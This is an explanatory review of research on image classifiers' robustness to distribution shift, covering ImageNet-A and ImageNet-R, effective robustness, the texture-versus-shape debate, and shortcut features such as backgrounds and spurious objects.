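*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built ImageNet-A from images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The researchers downloaded images from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, then discarded any that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also manually removed images with several objects, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). This left 7,500 images from 200 ImageNet classes.

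ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A is uninformative because the selection of images determined it in advance. *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that other networks reliably fail on the same images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that this depends on the other network's ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is what guessing among 200 classes would give. For models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

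That sudden bend at ResNet-50's level comes from how the images were selected. An exam made up of the questions one student got wrong will be nearly impossible for weaker students with the same gaps, while slightly better students can improve quickly. Scores near zero on ImageNet-A therefore show that networks shared many mistakes and that such images were easy enough to find online, but the fast progress afterwards doesn't show a general gain in robustness. Later researchers also found wrong labels in the set, which is another reason for caution.

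### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: art instead of photographs

ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The workers who filtered the original ImageNet were told to avoid drawings and paintings. A closely related set, ImageNet-Sketch, contains only sketches. Images in both sets lack much of the colour and surface detail of real objects but keep enough of their form for people to recognise them.

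In the tests by Taori and colleagues, the best model without extra training data scored 57.8% on ImageNet-R. It was trained with adversarial examples and did 7.5 points better than its ImageNet accuracy predicted, so an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy would have scored about 50%. These scores should be read with some caution, because a network trained on ImageNet has had little chance to learn that a bronze statue of a dog should count as a dog. People make this connection without being taught, but it depends on a labeling convention as well as on seeing the shape.

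### Why better scores did not mean more robust networks

These tests use different images and classes, which makes it hard to tell whether a new network is more robust or just better at ImageNet. To address this, Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard networks trained only on ImageNet, many that used a method meant to make them more robust, and 30 trained on much more data.

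When researchers plotted each standard network's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test, the points fell close to a straight line. ImageNet accuracy explained essentially all of the variation in accuracy between standard networks on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. The relation is closest to linear on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), stretching differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is larger than one from 50% to 55% because it halves the number of errors.

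Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty *d* and each network a skill *s*, and the network is right with probability Φ(*s* − *d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set have mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

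Suppose two test sets have no spread in difficulty (σ = 0), with μ = 0 for one and μ = 0.5 for the harder one. A network with skill 0.5 scores 69% on the first and 50% on the second, a loss of 19 points. A network with skill 1 scores 84% and 69%, a loss of only 15, though the two networks differ only in skill and neither has a special ability to handle harder images. Recht and colleagues don't claim that real networks work this way, but the model shows that a smaller drop can come from general improvement alone.

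Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with what the line predicts for it. They call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network *f* on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that a standard network with the same acc₁ would have. To see how this works, suppose that β(*x*) = 1.1*x* − 20, with accuracies in per cent, and take four invented networks:

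| Network | Standard accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 57% | 62% | +5 |
| D | 60% | 46% | 50% | +4 |

B is 11 points more accurate than A on the shifted images, but that is the gain the line predicts from its higher standard accuracy. C is less accurate than B on both tests, but it does better on the shifted images than its standard accuracy predicts. B is still the best of the four for practical use, since it makes the fewest mistakes on shifted images. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether a method does more than raise accuracy in general.

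D shows how effective robustness can mislead. If D is a version of A retrained for robustness, it gained 4 points of effective robustness but became less accurate on both tests. This also happens with real networks. Taori and colleagues used a test that scores a network on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50 versions among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the same network without that training.

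Most methods meant to make networks robust had little or no effect on robustness to the natural shifts. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of only 0.24 across the non-standard models. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted results on new photographs better than the average over all corruptions did, but training on them did not make networks robust to those photographs.

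Changing the amount of ImageNet data also moved networks along the line. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of the images and, in another experiment, removed up to 875 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but effective robustness stayed about the same.

Networks trained on far more images were the main exception, but their advantage on new photographs was small. In the best case, a network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend among standard models predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, where the best of these models scored 29.1 points above the prediction, though other models with extra data gained far less. In 2020, the year before OpenAI released CLIP, Taori and colleagues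 concluded that closing the gaps would probably take new algorithms and a better understanding of training data.

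## Did they recognise objects by texture or by shape?

When researchers gave an image the shape of one object and the texture of another, ImageNet-trained networks usually classified it by texture, while people nearly always classified it by shape. It is less clear whether the networks recognised ordinary photographs mainly by texture, because experiments that weaken one cue at a time have given opposite answers and researchers still disagree about how to compare the cues fairly.

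Part of the disagreement is about what counts as shape. Texture is a pattern that looks much the same wherever you sample it, like fur or brickwork. Global shape is the arrangement of an object's parts, including its outline. Local contours, or short pieces of edge, fall between the two. On a teapot, the crackled glaze is texture, the curve at the tip of the spout is a local contour, and the arrangement of spout, body and handle is global shape. Many experiments have only two categories, so local contours end up in either texture or shape.

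### How far small patches can take a network

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, networks that can't use global shape. Each is a version of ResNet-50 in which every entry of the final feature map depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The smallest patch covers about 1/600 of a 224 by 224 pixel image. A BagNet adds up the evidence from all the patches without using their positions.

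Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50. They used ImageNet and a modified copy called Stylized-ImageNet, in which a program had replaced the texture of every image with the style of a randomly chosen painting. These are the top-5 accuracies:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
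|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A network limited to 33-pixel patches, with no access to global shape, had a top-5 error of 13.6% on ImageNet. AlexNet won the 2012 challenge with 16.4%, so the patch-based network could have competed with the best of that year. The same patches were much less useful on Stylized-ImageNet, where local detail no longer indicated the class.

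BagNets are stronger evidence about ImageNet than about ordinary networks. Their scores show that small patches contain enough information to classify most of the images, but a ResNet-50 has access to the whole image and might use it. A patch 33 pixels wide can also contain more than texture, such as an eye or the tip of a beak.

In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues tested ordinary networks with images that combined one object's outline with another's texture. Kayyam (2026) reports in *CNNs Don’t See Shape* that Baker's team kept the texture inside the object and left the background neutral. They put their conclusion in their paper's title, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*.

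### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known test comes from Geirhos and colleagues. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, all from 16 everyday categories. For animals, the textures were close-ups of skin or fur. For man-made objects, they mostly showed many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. The researchers replaced any image that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50 misclassified.

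They then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw the images as briefly as in the 2018 experiments on distorted images and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers again grouped the networks' ImageNet classes into the same categories. If a viewer gives the shape category for *n*ₛ images and the texture category for *n*ₜ images, then

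$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks gave more texture answers than shape answers, and ResNet-50 gave about three and a half times as many.

Several control experiments support this contrast. Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but these people still showed a substantial shape bias. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another photo collection, had a texture bias similar to that of one trained on ImageNet. In a version without style transfer, the researchers cut textures to the silhouettes of other objects and placed them on a white background. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker.

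The formula leaves out every image for which the viewer gives neither the shape category nor the texture category. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report how often this happened with their own ResNet-50. It gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images, the texture category for 48.4%, and neither for the other 40%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%.

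Cue conflict also measures only which cue the network's answer matches, not how much the network depends on each cue. Suppose a network gives three points to the class that matches the texture and two to the class that matches the shape, then picks the class with the most points. It classifies every conflict image by texture, so its shape bias is 0%. Yet removing the texture from ordinary photographs would not reduce its accuracy, because the two points for shape are enough to pick the right class. A network that ignored shape completely would also have a shape bias of 0%, but it would fail on every photograph without texture, so telling the two networks apart takes a different experiment.

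### Where the preference for texture came from

Hermann and colleagues first checked whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. The cleanest of their three sets used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter (the texture) form a different, large letter (the shape). Both letters come from the same alphabet and differ only in size, so neither task is harder in principle. The two networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large ones.

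So the networks could learn shape when the labels required it. Hermann and colleagues changed parts of the training one at a time to find out why the networks favoured texture after training on ImageNet.

The standard procedure for training on ImageNet cuts a random rectangle out of each image, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no recognisable outline. Using a fixed crop from the centre instead raised shape bias in all four networks tested, by 5 to 9 percentage points. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

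Other changes had larger effects when combined. The table shows ResNet-50 with each change added to those above it:

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise on half the images | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
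| Distortions on three quarters of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled while texture answers halved, so the higher bias isn't just a loss of sensitivity to texture. Geirhos and colleagues got an even larger change by training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, which raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. (Whether such training also makes networks more robust is a separate question.)

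The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues tested SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels to match differently altered versions of the same image. A SimCLR-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for a comparable network trained with labels. But a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, which suggests that the alterations caused the increase. The comparison is limited because the researchers retrained the last layers of every network on ImageNet labels, so only the earlier layers differed in their objective.

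Replacing convolution in ResNet-50 with local attention, in which nearby positions exchange information according to their content, had almost no effect on its shape bias, which went from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates, had a shape bias of 20.3%. Among 16 accurate ImageNet models, those with higher accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias, the reverse of the trade-off in the table, so shape bias isn't a reliable sign of accuracy.

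Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside texture-biased networks. They froze the networks and trained a linear classifier to predict either the shape or the texture category of a conflict image from the output of the last convolutional layer. For AlexNet, the classifier got the shape right for 77.9% of the images and the texture for 65.6%. For ResNet-50, it got the shape right for 66.2% and the texture for 80.9%. Guessing would give 6.25%. Both networks therefore contained a good deal of information about shape, though it rarely determined their classifications. Accuracy on shape fell in later layers, so some of this information was lost before the output.

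### What is wrong with the conflict images?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the cue-conflict test:

1. Style transfer copies more than texture. An image of a boat with the texture of chairs also contains the chairs' colours and pieces of their outlines.
2. The texture covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks collect evidence from every position, so the texture category gets more of it.
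3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape.

The control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues give some support to the second criticism, since the networks' texture bias was weaker when the texture stayed inside a silhouette. However, a sharp outline on a white background also makes the shape easier to detect, so it's hard to say how much the background contributed. The third criticism is harder to assess. People told to name the texture still leaned towards shape, but they used the same icons. The icons alone seem unlikely to produce a shape bias of 95.9%, though no control experiment rules out a smaller effect.

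Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people could recognise both cues in the conflict images. They had 88 people name the shapes and textures, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The people tested by Geirhos and colleagues had named nearly all the original texture photographs correctly, so style transfer must have made many of the textures hard to identify. People may therefore have chosen shape partly because it was the only cue they could name.

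The shape-bias formula also leaves out how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues compare a model that gives the shape category for 8% of images and the texture category for 2% with one that gives them for 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second gives one of these categories ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise when a network gets worse at using texture and no better at using shape. Training on adversarial examples appeared to increase ResNet-50's preference for shape in cue-conflict tests, but when Kim and colleagues measured the two cues separately, they found that this training had not increased the network's use of either.

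The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When any ImageNet class could be the answer, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested averaged 4% accuracy for shape and 21% for texture on the conflict images. When only the test's own categories counted, they averaged 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the shorter one, so the networks favoured texture in both cases, but much more strongly with the full list. The shorter list allows a fairer comparison with people, who had only 16 options, while the full list is closer to how the networks normally work.

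Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the conflict images with purer examples of shape and texture. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. For each image, they rank all the network's classes by score and note the rank *r* of the correct class. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/*r* over that cue's images. If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Unlike shape bias, this method gives a separate number for each cue.

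A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, almost perfectly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict images. But the researchers selected categories in which one cue was especially distinctive and made the two sets about equally recognisable, so a balanced result doesn't show which cue dominates in an average photograph. They also validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected for different kinds of training, such as a higher shape preference after training meant to encourage shape. This check is reasonable, but it isn't independent evidence that those expectations were right.

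### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy viewers lose when an ordinary photograph loses one kind of information. They selected 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a six-by-six grid.
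- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names, which avoids the problem with the icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table shows relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals:

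| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
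| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture but only 28% when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test had made this look like a texture bias. The finer shuffle also hurt people most, but they kept 76% of their accuracy. CLIP came closest to the human results overall. With modern training, the same ResNet-50 design kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle. EfficientNet, a newer design, kept even less than the standard ResNet-50.

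The two shuffles roughly indicate the size of the structures ResNet-50 relied on. The pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. Since ResNet-50 did well with the larger pieces and badly with the smaller ones, much of what it used probably fitted into 75 pixels but not into 37. BagNets do well with patches even smaller than 37 pixels, so an ordinary ResNet-50 evidently doesn't work like a BagNet, even though it could have learned to.

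Besides breaking up shapes, the fine shuffle creates ten straight seams across the image, while the coarse shuffle creates four. People may be able to ignore the seams, but a network that wasn't trained on them may treat them as edges, so the seams could account for some of the lost accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble the shuffle, which could explain part of the improvement in the modern networks.

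The choice of photographs probably made texture look less important than it is. For most categories, Burgert and colleagues picked the images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Such images are likely to contain several strong cues that agree, so a network can lose one and still get the answer right. When the researchers tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy with reduced texture was 62%, compared with 80% on the selected photographs. With local shape disrupted, it was 24%, compared with 28%. The full test is also harder because there are more classes to confuse, so the selection of images may not explain the whole difference. The networks still depended considerably on texture, although local shape mattered more in 88% of the classes.

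The scoring also put networks at a disadvantage. A network was marked correct only if it assigned the right category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, ResNet-50 scored 36% with local shape disrupted, and ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%, about the same as people. The change hardly affects the ranking of the cues, but it shrinks the gap between modern networks and people.

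### Were the alterations equally strong?

A larger loss of accuracy can mean that a network depends more on the missing cue, or that the alteration removed more information. Burgert and colleagues scored how much texture or shape their alterations left, with an untouched image scoring 1. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape, so the shuffle seems to be the more drastic change.

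The two scores measure different things, though, so comparing them directly doesn't settle whether the networks relied on texture or shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that moving an image sideways by five pixels sharply reduces its shape score, even though the object stays just as recognisable. They propose comparing alterations by how much harder each one makes it to tell the categories apart.

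Their method first turns every image into a list of numbers that describe its fine and coarse patterns in different regions. These come from a fixed mathematical procedure, so no trained network is involved. The researchers then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images. In the resulting space, *S*_B measures how far apart the categories are, and *S*_W measures how spread out the images within each category are. The ratio *J* = *S*_B / *S*_W is high when the categories form tight, distant clusters. The Semantic Degradation Index is

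$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If *J* is 4 for the clean images and 3 after blurring, the SDI is 0.25. A shape distortion that also lowers *J* to 3 counts as equally damaging.

Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the image over a grid, each at many strengths. They tested five convolutional networks: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4. At similar SDI values, all five lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. The researchers conclude that the networks depended more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

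But the matching may not be what reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracies at one typical strength of each alteration, without any matching:

| Network | Accuracy kept under blur | Accuracy kept under warping |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |

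Four of the five networks lost more accuracy under blur even before the matching, which changed the order only for EfficientNet. Much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues therefore probably comes from using different alterations. Warping keeps neighbouring parts of the image together and creates no seams. Blur damages edges more than a bilateral filter does. Burgert and colleagues measured a shape score of 0.66 after blur, compared with 0.80 after the filter. A network that fails on a blurred image could therefore be missing texture, fine contours or both.

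The index is also open to question. Two alterations can do equal damage to these handcrafted measurements but remove different amounts of the information that a neural network or a person would use. Jiang and colleagues also reduced each image to as many as 512 numbers, then fitted their space to the same 800 clean images they used to calculate *J*_clean. With so many numbers and so few images, some of the apparent separation between categories may be due to chance, and almost any change to the images would reduce it. Three other ways of measuring the separation gave broadly similar trends, which gives some reassurance about the formula but less about the handcrafted features.

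Since the researchers followed the same procedure for choosing photographs, they probably inherited its bias towards easy images. They also tested no human observers on the altered images, so their experiment can't show whether people would lose more accuracy under blur too. The experiment does establish that the ranking of shape and texture depends on how researchers remove them. A convincing answer would need several alterations of each cue and a measure of damage based partly on human performance.

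### Is texture bias built into convolution?

Kayyam takes the strongest position for texture, arguing in an ICML 2026 paper that convolutional networks have a texture bias because of their design and that more data won't remove it. Small filters respond to local patterns, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape.

Kayyam trained networks from scratch on simple 28-by-28-pixel images of either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, so the networks could use shape or texture to tell the two classes apart. All of them classified these images almost perfectly. When he swapped the textures to put the cues in conflict, accuracy collapsed because the predictions followed the texture. Suppressing one cue at a time also showed that these networks relied more on texture, since they did better on images with only texture than on images with only shape.

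It is hard to attribute this to convolution, because a fully connected network, which has no small filters or pooling, and a vision transformer also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The task itself may favour texture. The texture-only images were also textured all over, while the training images had texture only inside the object. Kayyam filled the whole image to avoid revealing the object's shape, but this gave the networks extra texture to work with, much like the backgrounds in the original conflict images.

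When Kayyam limited how many units in a convolutional network could be active at once, the network relied more on shape in this task but did no better on textured versions of two standard sets of small images. Architecture can therefore influence which cue a network uses, though this does not mean that convolution makes texture bias inevitable.

Most of the evidence from larger experiments suggests that the bias comes from training. Training ResNet-50 on different images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change in design, and replacing its convolutions with attention left the bias about the same. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s depended more on texture when trained on satellite photographs and more on colour when trained on medical images. Kayyam replies that training on altered images changes a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, so the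 bias returns when conditions change. That may be true, but testing it would require comparing such networks under many new conditions, and two kinds of geometric figure are not enough.

### Local contours and global shape

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In the abstract of *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes most evidence of shape bias to "local fragments" rather than to the object's overall structure. Burgert and colleagues similarly found that ResNet-50 depends on local shape. They count a fragment of contour as shape, whereas Kayyam uses the word only for how the fragments fit together.

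Cue-conflict scores also don't separate the use of local edges from the use of an object's overall shape. Kim and colleagues compared how well models recognised each category from the shape in a conflict image, from a drawing of its edges and from its silhouette. Results on the conflict images correlated mainly with those on the edge drawings, not with those on the silhouettes. A network could therefore raise its shape bias by getting better at local edges, without learning more about the object as a whole.

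The coarse shuffle also doesn't show how much people depend on global shape. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the nine pieces of the image were out of order, presumably because one piece showing a dog's face is enough to rule out the other 15 categories. Silhouettes are a better test because they contain no texture or inner detail. Geirhos and colleagues found that people recognised black silhouettes much more accurately than the networks did, and the difference was even larger for edge drawings. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so some of their errors may come from the unfamiliar style. Silhouettes also leave out part of an object's shape. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that inner contours, shading and shadows convey shape too.

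The BagNet results avoid the problem of unfamiliar images, because each network was tested on the kind of image it was trained on. ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy was only 6.5 points higher than that of the BagNet with 33-pixel patches on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 30.1 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50 was therefore able to use larger structures when small patches were no longer enough, but these structures could add little to its accuracy on ImageNet.

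## What other shortcuts did they learn, and why does training favour them?

Convolutional networks also learned to use backgrounds, objects that often appear beside the labelled one, small sets of spatial frequencies, and signs of which hospital had taken an X-ray. Training favours such cues because any cue that predicts the label lowers the training error, and because gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step, learns easily available cues first. Experiments on real images support the first reason well, while most of the direct evidence for the second comes from artificial data.

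### Animals in unfamiliar places

Camera traps photograph wildlife automatically when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) took advantage of this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They collected 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on images from ten of the cameras. They then tested it on images taken on other days at the same ten sites and on images from nine new sites.

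| Test images | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled at new sites, although they were in the same region and the overall mix of animals was similar. But each site had its own mix, so the background was a clue to the species. If one camera recorded mostly opossums, the network could learn to associate the rocks and bushes in front of that camera with opossums.

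Cropping removed most of the background and narrowed the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 points to 11. It also enlarged the animal, which probably helped at every site. Even with cropped images, the error at new sites was more than double the error at familiar ones. A crop keeps any vegetation around the animal, as well as the lighting, which was infrared for some cameras and a white flash for others. The experiment therefore shows that the network depended on the location, but the background was only part of what changed between sites.

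More images of the same places hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the training images from each site to 83.4% with all of them. Locating the animals transferred better than naming them. The error of networks that drew boxes around animals rose by only about 30% at new sites. *WildIng* (2026) combines the dataset with photographs from the African savanna to test recognition across regions.

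### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds to separate the effect of the background from that of other differences between places. In *Noise or Signal*, they grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. In one test set, each object appeared on a background from another image of the same class. In a second, the background came from a random class, so it no longer indicated the object's class.

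Pasting objects onto new backgrounds lowered accuracy even when the background came from an image of the same class. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 91–97% on the original images but only 70–85% on these pasted ones, perhaps because the objects had rough edges. The fair comparison is therefore between pasted images with same-class backgrounds and pasted images with random ones. Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower with random backgrounds for networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained on the nine classes alone.

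Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on images with the object removed. These networks recognised 40–50% of ordinary images, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy came from the size of the patch covering the object, because a network trained only on objects without backgrounds still classified about 23% of the covered images correctly. Most of the rest must have come from the backgrounds.

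A network trained on the ordinary nine-class images classified about 35% of them correctly with their original backgrounds but incorrectly with random ones. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. In this worst-case test, at least one background in the collection fooled the network for 87.5% of the objects. Some backgrounds worked on many objects, including an insect background that made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the other objects as insects.

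Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on backgrounds alone, yet they tended to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading. They had become better at using both the object and the background. It is less clear why networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds than those trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that training with finer classes reduced the gap between the two pasted sets by only 2.3 points, and that training with more images made no noticeable difference.

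The experiment didn't test people, who also use context, so it can't show how much background use is excessive. Neutral backgrounds also make unusual pictures, such as a dog on solid black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three neutral backgrounds as controls (black, white and random noise), so one can check whether a result depends on the choice of background.

### Objects that stand in for the class

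A misleading background may make one class only slightly more likely. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for stronger effects. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a network predict a class when the object is absent, as when a network labels an image of an empty bird feeder "hummingbird".

For each class *k*, they split the network's score for an image *x* into contributions from separate patterns:

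$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + c_k$$

Here αₗ is the contribution of pattern *l* and *c*ₖ is a constant. To find the patterns, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer by the class's weights, then found the directions in which the results varied most across the class's training images. One pattern in the hummingbird class was the feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%.

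A person then checked ten patterns per class. For each pattern, the person saw the five training images where it was strongest, heat maps of the regions responsible, and an artificial image made by changing the pixels of a plain grey image to strengthen the pattern. If the artificial image mostly showed something other than the object and the other evidence agreed, the person labelled the pattern a spurious feature. Checking all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

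The artificial images are recognisable only if the network was trained against adversarial examples, so the researchers used such a network for the search. They then tested ordinary networks on real photographs. Several also classified graffiti as a freight car and eucalyptus leaves as a koala, with no train or koala in the picture. They labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Ordinary test accuracy can easily miss such failures, because few test images show a feeder without a hummingbird.

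To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, showing the feature without the class object. They scored each network by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random genuine test image of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random one of these photographs. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained on the usual 1,000 classes, had an average AUC of 0.803, and a vision transformer had 0.850.

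Both did better, with AUCs of 0.910 and 0.917, after training first on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The larger version has separate classes for some of the spurious objects, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it is penalised for calling a feeder a hummingbird. The smaller version contains almost nothing to discourage this. But the improvement was uneven, and networks still relied heavily on American flags to recognise flagpoles.

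These AUCs don't measure how often networks fail on ordinary photographs of feeders or graffiti, because the researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks had already misclassified it. ImageNet-A similarly kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. A random photograph of a feeder would probably mislead fewer networks.

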